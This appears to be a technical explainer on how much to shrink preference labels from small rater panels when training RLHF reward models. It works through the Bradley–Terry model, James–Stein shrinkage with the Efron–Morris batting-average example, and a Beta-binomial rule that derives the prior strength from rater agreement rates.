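# How much to shrink human preference labels drawn from only a few raters

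## How a few votes become a reward target

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human preferences, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison, and a developer collects thousands of them. The developer then uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores any response to any prompt, and tunes the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

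Developers use RLHF where no answer key exists. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of choosing between two poems and points out that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. The drawback is that a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with any effects of the rater's background and the rating screen.

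Because raters often disagree but their time costs money, a comparison usually gets votes from only two to five people. Their vote share, the fraction who chose the first response, is a rough estimate of the population share p, the fraction who would choose it if every eligible rater voted. Before training on this estimate, developers have to decide how much to trust it and whether to pull it toward a more moderate value.

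### From votes to scores

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the two responses, and let z = r₁ − r₂ be the reward margin. The probability that a rater chooses the first response is then

P(first) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A margin of 0 gives 50%. A margin of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73.1%, and a margin of 3 gives 95.3%. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the percentage, because only the difference between them matters.

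To train the model, the developer gives each comparison a target t and minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −[ t · ln σ(z) + (1 − t) · ln(1 − σ(z)) ].

A hard label sets the target t to 0 or 1, and a soft label sets it in between. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use the vote share as the soft label in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The choice of t matters because the slope of the loss with respect to the margin z is σ(z) − t. Training therefore widens the margin when the predicted probability σ(z) is below t and narrows it when the probability is above t.

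Suppose the current margin is 1 and two of three raters chose the first response. With the majority's hard label, t = 1, the slope is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, so training widens the margin. Training on this comparison alone would widen it forever, because σ(z) never reaches 1 at a finite margin. With the soft label, t = 2/3, the slope is 0.731 − 0.667 = +0.064, so training instead narrows the margin toward ln 2, about 0.69.

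### Ways of writing the votes down

The target that requires the least labeling is a single vote. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) samples one vote for each comparison and trains on it, even though its dataset has four. A single vote is a hard label and often reflects the minority preference, but it is right on average because it equals 1 with probability exactly p.

Majority vote is the standard practice, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diverging Preferences*. With an even number of raters, it needs a rule for ties, and the choice of rule can greatly affect the labels. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tried several rules on a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers judge every comparison. The expert and crowd labels were opposite on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on the rule used when the two raters in a group disagreed.

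Using the vote share as the target preserves how the raters split. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the share as a sampling estimate, in which the average of M binary votes approximates the true preference probability if M is large enough. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side and discard comparisons where the share is exactly one half. Zhang and colleagues test a variant that treats every vote as its own training example. The losses for n votes on one comparison add up to n times the loss for their vote share, so this variant differs only in giving more weight to comparisons with more raters.

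Finally, a developer can discard outlying ratings before counting the rest. NVIDIA does this in its HelpSteer datasets, and it has a large effect on the votes.

### What the public datasets contain

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked for three to five raters for each HelpSteer2 comparison. Each rater chose a whole number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero. The researchers kept the three most similar ratings, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If the three spanned more than two points, they discarded the comparison. For instance, they would discard one rated −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the three closest ratings (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. That rule removed 10% of comparisons. Another 22% had a rounded average of zero, as −1, −1 and 1 do. The researchers excluded those from training too,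 which left 7,118 pairs.

Together, these two rules remove every set of three ratings that disagree on direction. Because the scale has no zero, two ratings that point in opposite directions and lie within two points of each other must be −1 and 1. Three ratings that mix −1 and 1 average to plus or minus one third, which rounds to zero. Any three ratings that remain therefore point the same way, and a vote share computed from them is always 0 or 1.

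Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a larger scale in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 raters and again three to five per comparison. They released the comparisons that average to zero but did not train on them. An audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how little disagreement is left in the release. The auditors hid one rating at a time and, wherever the remaining ratings agreed on a direction, checked whether the hidden one agreed too. It did in 96.35% of cases when the others expressed slight preferences, and in 100% of cases when they expressed stronger ones. If each comparison has exactly three ratings, the audit's counts imply 2,349 unanimous comparisons and 118 that split 2–1. The 100% results from NVIDIA's filter and is not evidence about raters, because the filter would already have removed a comparison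 with ratings of 2, 2 and −1, which span three points.

MultiPref, which both Jha and Kaufmann and colleagues used, is the least processed of the three datasets. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale that includes a tie, and their individual answers are public. Zhang and colleagues count diverging preferences in about 39% of its comparisons, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2 when the discarded ratings are restored. Their count excludes comparisons where every rater had a slight preference or none. Jha found that the two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons.

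Published studies usually measure agreement with the quadratic-weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters per comparison | κ before filtering | κ after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,118 after filtering | 3–5 | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 after filtering | 3–5 | – | 0.890 |
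| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | 0.268 | – |

Zhang and colleagues get a lower raw figure for HelpSteer2, 0.389, because they infer preferences from the difference between two separate helpfulness scores, while the table's 0.489 comes from direct choices. With either figure, the filter accounts for most of the difference between "moderate" and "strong" agreement in HelpSteer2. Studying how raters disagree, or estimating a suitable amount of shrinkage from the votes, requires the unfiltered data.

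### How noisy a panel of three is

Suppose 70% of the population prefers the first response, and three raters drawn at random vote. The number of votes for the first response follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that it wins 2–1 is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 0.44.

| Votes (first–second) | Probability | Majority label | Vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.343 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2–1 | 0.441 | 1 | 0.67 |
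| 1–2 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0–3 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.00 |

The majority picks the wrong response in the last two rows, which is 21.6% of the time. A single rater would be wrong 30% of the time and a panel of five 16.3%, so paying for five ratings instead of one cuts the error rate by a little less than half. Panels make more errors on closer calls, with a panel of three wrong 42.5% of the time at p = 0.55 but only 2.8% at p = 0.9.

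The vote share also performs poorly. At p = 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. 37% of panels are unanimous even though three in ten people hold the minority view, so a unanimous panel is weak evidence of a unanimous public.

This arithmetic assumes that each rater has a settled opinion, but real raters sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that a fair part of the spread in votes comes from individual raters' judgments varying from day to day, and that asking the whole population once would not remove this variation.

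Sampling noise can also look like a difference between groups. On the MultiPref comparisons where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers agreed with each other, the experts and crowd workers picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha takes this as a sign that it matters whom one hires, and it may well matter, but chance alone could produce about the same rate. Two pairs drawn from a single population with p = 0.8 would pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each pair is unanimous.

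### Shrinkage, and four views of it

Shrinkage moves an estimate from the observed value toward a prior mean. The easiest way to picture it is to add imaginary votes. With two of them, one for each response, a 3–0 panel becomes

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

Shrinkage lowers the target for a 3–0 panel from 1 to 0.8, and the margin that fits it from infinity to ln 4, about 1.39. It lowers the target for a 2–1 panel from 0.67 to 0.6. If the population share is 0.7, shrinkage improves the first estimate and makes the second slightly worse. Whether it improves estimates overall depends on how many imaginary votes one adds. The Beta-binomial rule gives a formula for that number.

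Researchers and practitioners can take four positions on this:

- **Shrink every label.** Small panels produce extreme vote shares by luck, so pull all of them toward a common value.
- **Train on the raw votes.** The reward model already averages over thousands of comparisons as it learns, so correcting each label beforehand is unnecessary and may do harm.
- **Keep disagreement intact.** A split vote often records a real difference between people, and the model should reproduce it; Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models so that the fraction of them favouring a response matches the fraction of people who do.
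- **Shrink raters instead of comparisons.** Some people are more reliable than others, so estimate each rater's reliability and weight the votes by it; in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) the estimates for HelpSteer2's raters run from 0.479 to 0.699.

### An estimate, a training target, a test answer

Part of the dispute comes from people using the same label for different jobs.

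Sometimes a developer wants to know how people divide on one comparison, perhaps to decide whether to buy more votes on it. The label is then an estimate of p, and only its closeness to p matters. The rest of the dataset won't cancel the error from an unlucky 0–3 vote.

A reward model is trained on many similar comparisons, so raw votes that are too high on some and too low on others can average out to something near the truth. Shrinking labels toward one half biases them all toward smaller margins, and averaging does not remove that bias. A shrunken label can therefore be a better estimate but a worse training target. Whether this happens in practice needs to be tested.

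A test answer is a label used to grade a finished model. Shrinking a label toward one half never moves it past one half, so it cannot change a model's accuracy against the majority vote. Noise in the votes still lowers that accuracy. When 70% of the population prefers one option (p = 0.7), a perfect model that always picks the population's favourite would match a three-person majority only 78.4% of the time. Noise also affects the scoring of probabilities. Halpern and colleagues prove that the squared error measured against a few votes is a biased estimate of the error against the whole population. With n raters, the estimate is too high by p(1 − p)/n on average, so a model that predicts exactly 0.7 still shows an average squared error of 0.07 with three raters.

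In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), labels from a single rater were useful for training reward models but too noisy for testing them. The researchers trained the models on preference pairs sampled from a chatbot's user traffic, then evaluated them on two test sets. Scores on the single-rater test set did not reliably separate trained models from an untrained baseline. Scores did separate them on a test set where three raters agreed unanimously, and models trained on single-rater labels still performed strongly there. Comparisons on which three people agree are also likely to be easier, so some of the contrast may come from difficulty rather than cleaner labels.

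## The case for shrinking every label: the James–Stein result

The argument for shrinking every label starts from a theorem about noisy measurements. Suppose a statistician measures several unrelated quantities once each. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that with three or more quantities, another rule has a lower expected total squared error whatever the true values are. No such rule exists for one or two quantities.

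The theorem assumes that each measurement Xᵢ follows a normal distribution around its true mean θᵢ, with a known variance that is the same for all of them. In units where that variance is 1, the raw measurements have an expected total squared error of k, the number of means. Stein showed that something better exists but gave no formula ready for use. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied one:

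estimateᵢ = μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) · (Xᵢ − μ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μ)².

Here μ is any fixed value that the statistician picks in advance. The expected total error is 2 when every true mean equals μ, and it rises toward k, without reaching it, as the true means move away from μ.

### Why pulling everything in helps

Let D be the sum of the squared distances between the true means and μ. Each measurement adds noise of variance 1, so S averages D + k, and the measured values on average lie farther from μ in total than the true means do. Stein pointed out that if k is large, the raw values are almost certainly too spread out as a set.

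To find how far to pull the labels toward μ, suppose we multiply every distance from μ by the same factor c. Noise then contributes c²k to the expected error, and the pull contributes (1 − c)²D. The sum is smallest at c = D/(D + k). We don't know D, but S estimates D + k, so c is roughly 1 − k/S. The exact formula uses k − 2 instead of k to correct for dividing by S, which is random.

A badly chosen μ does little harm because S comes from the data. A poor choice makes S large, which keeps the factor close to 1. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives an upper limit for the expected error, k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + D). For 1,000 means whose true spread around μ matches the noise (D = 1,000), the limit is about 502, half the error of the raw values. If all 1,000 true means lie ten noise standard deviations from μ, the limit is 990, still 1%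 below the error of the raw values.

Statisticians often pull toward the average of the measurements, X̄, instead of a fixed point. The formula becomes

estimateᵢ = X̄ + (1 − (k − 3)/V) · (Xᵢ − X̄), where V = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)².

Estimating the target uses up one more measurement, so this version needs at least four means. In both versions, the factor can turn negative when the measurements are very close together. Setting it to zero in those cases lowers the expected error further.

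Efron and Morris also derive the formula another way, by assuming that the true means come from a normal distribution of unknown variance and estimating that variance from the measurements. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, and most proposals for shrinking votes use some form of it.

### Eighteen batting averages

The statistician John Tukey told a 1972 meeting that such methods would save no more than ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris replied by testing them on baseball data. They took 18 major-league players who each had exactly 45 at-bats (official turns at batting) early in the 1970 season. They used those at-bats to predict each player's batting average, the fraction of at-bats that produce a hit, for the rest of the season. They wanted one extreme case and chose Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, an exceptional hitter in earlier years, who was batting .400. The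 other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

The variance of a batting average depends on the player's true ability, which the theorem does not allow. Efron and Morris therefore converted each average y to √45 · arcsin(2y − 1), which has a variance close to 1 for any true average between .15 and .85. On this scale, (k − 3)/V was 0.791, so the formula moved each player's average 79% of the way to the group mean.

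On the converted scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. In ordinary batting averages, the root-mean-square error fell from .065 to .035. The rest-of-season averages are noisy too, which adds error to both methods alike, so the real advantage was probably a little larger.

Most of that gain came from the group average, though. Predicting .265 for all 18 players gives a root-mean-square error of .037. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, also note how well the group average does alone. Forty-five at-bats are too few to show much about which of two professionals is the better hitter. The formula is useful because it calculates the low weight on each player's own average from the data, so nobody has to guess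 it.

### The total improves, but single estimates may not

Shrinkage lowered Clemente's estimate from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346. The raw average was .054 too high and the shrunken one .056 too low, so shrinking made his estimate very slightly worse. It also worsened the estimates for two players whose early averages happened to be accurate.

The damage to one estimate can be much greater in theory. Stein worked out a case with k means, where one true mean is √k noise standard deviations from the target and all the others are exactly on it. Shrinkage gives the outlier an expected squared error of about k/4, compared with 1 for its raw measurement. With 1,000 means, the outlier's error is about 250 times larger, even though the total error falls by about half. Stein advised breaking up very large problems and shrinking each part separately. A developer could do this by estimating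 one amount of shrinkage for coding prompts and another for poems.

Whether to accept this trade depends on what the estimates are for. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson imagine two people who have the same data and want to estimate the same three quantities. One cares about the sum of the errors and should shrink, while the other cares about each quantity for its own sake and doesn't have that reason to shrink. The philosophers conclude that the evidence alone does not determine the estimate. A developer who wants accurate vote shares across a whole dataset is like the first person, and one deciding whether a particular comparison needs more votes is closer to the second.

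Efron and Morris offer a compromise, the limited-translation rule. It uses the James–Stein estimate unless that would move a value by more than a set distance, in which case it moves the value by only that distance. In their main example the cap is 0.68 noise standard deviations, whereas the uncapped formula moved Clemente by 1.56. The cap lowers the largest possible expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the raw average. However, it also gives up a fifth of the expected reduction in total squared error that James–Stein provides.

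| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk | Shrunk, with cap | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

The cap nearly fixes Clemente's prediction but makes Munson's worse. Munson was a good hitter on a bad run, so his estimate needed the full pull toward the mean. A cap limits the pull on every extreme value, including those that are extreme by luck. Over all 18 players, this cap raised the total squared error from 5.01 to about 5.8. A looser cap lowered the error to about 4.5, which is better than using no cap, but nobody could have known that before the season ended.

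Pericchi and Perez trace the problem to the assumption that true means follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, every value moves by the same proportion, so the most exceptional player moves farthest. They replace the normal distribution with ones that make exceptional players less surprising. With a double exponential distribution, the shift levels off at a maximum, much like the cap. With a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the shift approaches zero as values get very far from the group.

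### From 45 at-bats to three votes

A vote share, like a batting average, is a fraction of yes-or-no outcomes, and luck spreads vote shares out more than the population shares behind them. Pulling vote shares toward the middle will therefore reduce their total error on many datasets. But the James–Stein guarantee that this works whatever the true values are does not apply to vote shares.

Part of the trouble is the small number of votes. A share of three votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so its distribution is far from normal. Its variance is p(1 − p)/3, which is 0.083 at p = 0.5, 0.03 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 1. The arcsine conversion made the variance nearly constant for 45 at-bats, but it does not do this for three votes. With √3 in place of √45, the variance of the converted share is about 2.1 at p = 0.5, 1.05 at p = 0.9 and 0.6 at p = 0.95.

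James and Stein extend their result beyond normal distributions, but the safe amount of shrinkage then has an upper limit proportional to the smallest noise variance among the quantities. A comparison on which nearly everyone agrees has a variance close to zero, so including even one brings the limit close to zero.

Estimating the noise separately for each panel makes the problem worse. Putting the observed share p into p(1 − p)/3 gives a 2–1 panel an estimated variance of 0.074 and a 3–0 panel an estimated variance of zero. A rule based on these estimates would shrink the labels from split panels but leave the unanimous ones at 0 or 1, the targets that push a reward margin toward infinity. Any workable rule has to estimate the noise from many comparisons at once or assume the worst case.

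No rule could restore the guarantee. Suppose the whole population agrees on every comparison, so that each p is 0 or 1. Every panel is then unanimous and every raw vote share is exactly right, so any shrinkage adds error. Alam (1979), in *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities*, notes that for a single share, no rule beats the raw one at every p under squared error. The general result is the title of a 1982 paper, *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space*. It applies here because panels of three can produce only a finite number of results, however many comparisons a dataset has.

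The next table gives the expected squared error for a panel of three, first for the raw share and then for a share that keeps 60% of the raw share's distance from one half. This shrinkage is the same as adding two imaginary votes, one for each response.

| Population share p | Raw share | Shrunken share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.040 |

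Shrinkage greatly reduces error on close comparisons and slightly increases it when p is above about 0.88 or below 0.12. The case for shrinking every label therefore depends on enough comparisons falling between those values, and the Beta-binomial rule makes this an explicit assumption about how p varies. That seems likely to hold for data in which raters often disagree, such as MultiPref, but not for easy comparisons with clear winners.

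Votes also differ from batting averages in that their direction is arbitrary, since either response could have been listed first. Vassend and colleagues illustrate the general problem by adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Of the sampled cars, 40% are foreign and 60% domestic, and shrinkage pulls whichever figure one enters toward the same average of about 27%, so the two resulting estimates add up to less than 100%. Votes can produce the same kind of contradiction. If the average share for the first response in a dataset is 0.6 and the rule keeps 60% of each distance from that average, a 2–1 vote for the first response becomes 0.64. Swapping the two responses in that one comparison changes the estimate for the same response to 0.56. A target of one half gives 0.6 in either order, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the order of the responses carries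 information.

Panels of different sizes are easier to handle. Efron and Morris deal with unequal noise in a second example, which estimates rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. They shrink each city's measured rate toward the expected rate by the fraction Dᵢ/(A + Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the variance of the measured rate and A is the variance of the true rates. The city with the highest measured rate, 0.293 above expectation, had a standard deviation of 0.304, and its estimate fell to 0.035. The city with the second-highest rate, 0.214 above expectation, had a standard deviation of only 0.039, and its estimate fell only to 0.192. That moved it into first place, while the city that had been first dropped to twelfth. By the same logic, a label from five raters should be shrunk less than a label from three.

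Vote shares cannot produce anything like Stein's extreme case, because no share lies more than one half from the middle. But a cap also helps less here. With three raters and a target of one half, a shrinkage rule sets only two numbers, the estimate for a 2–1 panel and the estimate for a 3–0 panel. Clemente's record from earlier seasons marked him as exceptional, but a 3–0 panel from a population that agrees completely looks just like one from a population split 70 to 30, so a cap treats both the same way.

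### Shrinking the rewards of sampled answers

Researchers have recently applied James–Stein shrinkage to another small-sample problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question and a program marks them right or wrong. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline, usually the average reward for that question. With only two to eight answers per question, this average is about as noisy as a vote share.

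Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull each question's average reward toward the average of the whole batch. The best weight on the batch average is close to v/(s + v), where v is the noise variance of a question's average and s is the variance of the true averages across questions. They acknowledge that the classical guarantee does not directly apply to their non-normal rewards, and derive this weight without assuming any particular distribution. They tested the method against five other baselines on a small model learning school mathematics. Shrinkage scored 55.2% with two answers per question, 57.3% with four and 58.9% with eight, each less than one percentage point above the best competitor (54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3%). It had a larger effect on the noise in the training updates, which it reduced by 11% to 67% across four training runs.

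Yu, Kothawade and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage*, use a similar baseline to train a model that chooses the timing of an image generator's denoising steps for each prompt. They leave the generator unchanged. They prove that this baseline has a lower error than the unshrunken average when there are three or more prompts, but their proof assumes normally distributed rewards.

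*V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each question's estimate toward a separate model's prediction for that question instead of toward the batch average. It assumes the worst-case noise variance, so even a unanimous set of answers is shrunk somewhat, and it gives the prediction less weight when the answers clearly conflict with it. With three votes and a prediction of one half, its formula would put a 3–0 result at 0.83 and every 2–1 result at exactly 0.5. That would erase which option the majority preferred in every split vote, a serious loss for preference data.

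These results are weak evidence for shrinking human labels, because baselines and labels are used differently. Zeng and colleagues leave each answer's own reward out of its baseline, so an error in the baseline makes the updates noisier without pushing them in a consistent direction. A shrunken vote share, by contrast, is the training target itself, so the reward model learns whatever bias it contains. Zeng and colleagues also report gains in an experiment with a reward model trained on preferences, but there too they shrink the average score of sampled answers, not the preference labels.

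The samples also differ. One model generates all the answers to a question under the same conditions, and a developer can generate more without hiring anyone. Votes come from different people, each of whom may judge hundreds of comparisons with the same habits, which is why some researchers shrink estimates of raters instead. A rater who disagrees with the other three may want a different kind of response, whereas an answer that fails the checker is wrong.

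## How much to shrink a vote count: the Beta-binomial rule

No amount of shrinkage improves vote shares for every possible set of population shares, so a developer who wants to shrink has to assume something about how the population shares vary. The Beta-binomial rule assumes they follow a Beta distribution, one of a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. This assumption gives an exact formula for each label. For comparisons between two responses, the only figure the formula takes from the data is how often two raters agree.

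Two numbers determine a Beta distribution. The prior mean m is the average population share, and the prior strength M sets how closely the shares cluster around it. If m is one half, then at M = 2 every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With a smaller M, more of the shares are near 0 and 1, so more comparisons have a clear favourite. With a larger M, more of the shares are near one half, so more comparisons are close calls.

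### Deriving the rule

Before anyone votes, the probability density of p is proportional to

p^(mM − 1) · (1 − p)^((1 − m)M − 1).

Now n raters vote and k of them choose the first response. If the raters are a random sample and judge independently, the probability of that result is proportional to

p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

This holds even when individual raters waver. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each rater their own probability of choosing either response and defines the population share as the average of these probabilities. The votes then have the same distribution as if every rater had a fixed opinion.

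Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add:

p^(k + mM − 1) · (1 − p)^(n − k + (1 − m)M − 1).

The result is another Beta distribution. It is the one that would follow from M extra votes, of which mM went to the first response, and that is why M counts as a number of imaginary votes. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of this distribution:

estimate = (k + mM) / (n + M).

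The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the vote share and the prior mean:

estimate = w · (k/n) + (1 − w) · m, where w = n/(n + M).

The weight w also has an older interpretation. A single vote on a randomly chosen comparison has variance m(1 − m). The population shares themselves have variance m(1 − m)/(M + 1). The ratio of the second variance to the first is the intraclass correlation, ρ = 1/(M + 1). Solving for M gives (1 − ρ)/ρ, and putting that into w gives

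w = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when questions are added. Here each rater is like one test question. The weight w is the reliability of an n-person panel, meaning the correlation between its vote shares and those of another panel of the same size. If ρ is 0.5, one rater has a reliability of 0.5, three have 0.75 and five have 0.83.

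Shrinking by this rule moves each label toward the prior mean by the fraction M/(n + M) and lowers the expected squared error by the same fraction, compared with the raw vote share. The gain is therefore small when the rule changes the labels little. If the shares do not follow a Beta distribution, the rule is still the best linear rule, though a nonlinear rule may do better.

### Why the prior mean is one half

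Because the order of the two responses is usually arbitrary, a population share of p is as likely as one of 1 − p. The distribution of p is therefore symmetric around one half, so m = 1/2.

*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, ensured this symmetry by hiding the models' names and randomizing the left and right positions for each pair. Without such a step, the symmetry can fail. Jha found that preferences in MultiPref favor the second response by 1.78 to 1, or an average share of about 0.36 for the first.

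The fix for this lean depends on its cause. If better models appeared second more often, the developer can shuffle the order in the records, and m returns to one half. But if raters tend to pick whichever response they see second, shuffling the records only hides the bias. The developer would have to show some raters one order and other raters the reverse.

The symmetry argument also fails when the two options mean different things. *DIAG* (2026), a method for choosing mathematics questions to train on, uses the same formula to estimate how often questions on a topic will yield a usable preference pair. Because "usable" and "unusable" are not interchangeable, it sets m to the overall rate across topics. It fixes M at a small constant instead of estimating it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) has three to six raters judge whether TikTok content is anti-immigrant, and estimates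 the share who would say yes as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which sets m to one half and M to 2. The overall rate of yes votes would have been a more natural prior mean.

### From the agreement rate to the prior strength

Two random raters of a comparison with population share p agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The agreement rate A is the average of this over all comparisons. The average of p(1 − p) is m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, which comes to m(1 − m)(1 − ρ). With m = 1/2 that is (1 − ρ)/4, so

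A = 1 − (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

Solving for ρ, and then using M = (1 − ρ)/ρ, gives

ρ = 2A − 1 and M = 2(1 − A)/(2A − 1).

If raters always agree, M is 0 and the raw vote shares stay unchanged. If they agree only half the time, the lowest possible rate with two options, M is infinite and every label becomes one half.

To measure A, a developer calculates the fraction of rater pairs that agree on each comparison, then averages these fractions over the comparisons. With three raters, all three pairs agree after a 3–0 vote and one of the three agrees after a 2–1 vote. With five raters, six of the ten pairs agree after a 4–1 vote and four after a 3–2 vote. A dataset with one vote per comparison has no pairs, so the developer would need second votes on at least a sample of it.

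The prior can also be fitted directly. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 10,000 pairs of everyday actions and asked five raters which action in each pair was less ethical. They found the Dirichlet prior (the Beta extended to more than two options) that made the observed vote counts most probable, then added each pair's counts to it. They did this to estimate the best score any model could get on such divisive questions. For these pairs, the estimate was a cross-entropy of 0.498, where lower is better, and their best model scored 0.566.

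### One to five votes

If the agreement rate is 0.75, then M = 2 × 0.25/0.5 = 1, so the prior is worth one imaginary vote, split evenly between the two responses. A single vote for the first response becomes (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.75, and a 3–0 vote becomes 3.5/4 = 0.875. The table also covers a lower and a higher agreement rate.

| Votes | Raw share | A = 0.65 (M = 2.33) | A = 0.75 (M = 1) | A = 0.90 (M = 0.25) |
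|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 2–0 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.833 | 0.944 |
| 3–0 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.962 |
| 2–1 | 0.667 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.654 |
| 4–0 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.900 | 0.971 |
| 3–1 | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.735 |
| 5–0 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.917 | 0.976 |
| 4–1 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| 3–2 | 0.600 | 0.568 | 0.583 | 0.595 |

Tied votes stay at 0.5 in every column.

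Shrinkage changes unanimous labels the most. At an agreement rate of A = 0.75, a 3–0 label falls by 0.125 and a 2–1 label by only 0.042. The reward margin that fits a 3–0 label also depends more on A. It rises from 1.27 at A = 0.65 to 1.95 at A = 0.75 and 3.22 at A = 0.90, while the margin for a 2–1 label rises only from 0.38 to 0.64 over the same range. A developer who gets the agreement rate wrong will therefore mainly misjudge how strongly to reward responses that won unanimously.

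For panels of three, shrinking reduces the expected squared error by 44% at A = 0.65, 25% at A = 0.75 and 8% at A = 0.90. For a single vote at A = 0.75, it halves the error.

The target does not show how uncertain the estimate of p is. At A = 0.75, a single vote and a 4–1 panel both give a target of 0.75, although the standard deviation of p is 0.25 after the single vote and 0.16 after the panel. A reward model trained only on the targets treats the two comparisons identically.

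### Where real datasets fall

Published agreement rates for two-option judgments vary widely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters comparing two summaries of the same text agreed 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group hired without a screening test. Raters of generated videos in *WorldJen* agreed 66.9% of the time. Agreement was lowest in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time.

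| Judgments | A | M | 3–0 becomes | 2–1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | 56.0% | 7.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Summaries, hardest pairs | 65% | 2.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Generated videos | 66.9% | 1.96 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Summaries, training data | 72% | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 1.21 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| InstructGPT, separate raters | 77.3% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
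| Summaries, easiest pairs | 80% | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

For ordinary chatbot data, a prior worth about one vote is a reasonable starting point. The common practice of adding one imaginary vote to each side (M = 2) suits data where two raters agree two thirds of the time. Raters agree more often than that on labels like InstructGPT's, so M = 2 shrinks those labels somewhat too much.

The summarization project also allows a rough check of the rule. One rater matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time. At A = 0.72, 58% of three-person panels should be unanimous, and a fourth person should agree with a unanimous panel 85.1% of the time and with a 2–1 majority 61.7% of the time. Overall, the fourth person should agree with the majority 75.3% of the time, which is close to the observed 77%, given that other agreement rates in the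 project have margins of two to four percentage points. This check assumes that the researchers choose like any other rater.

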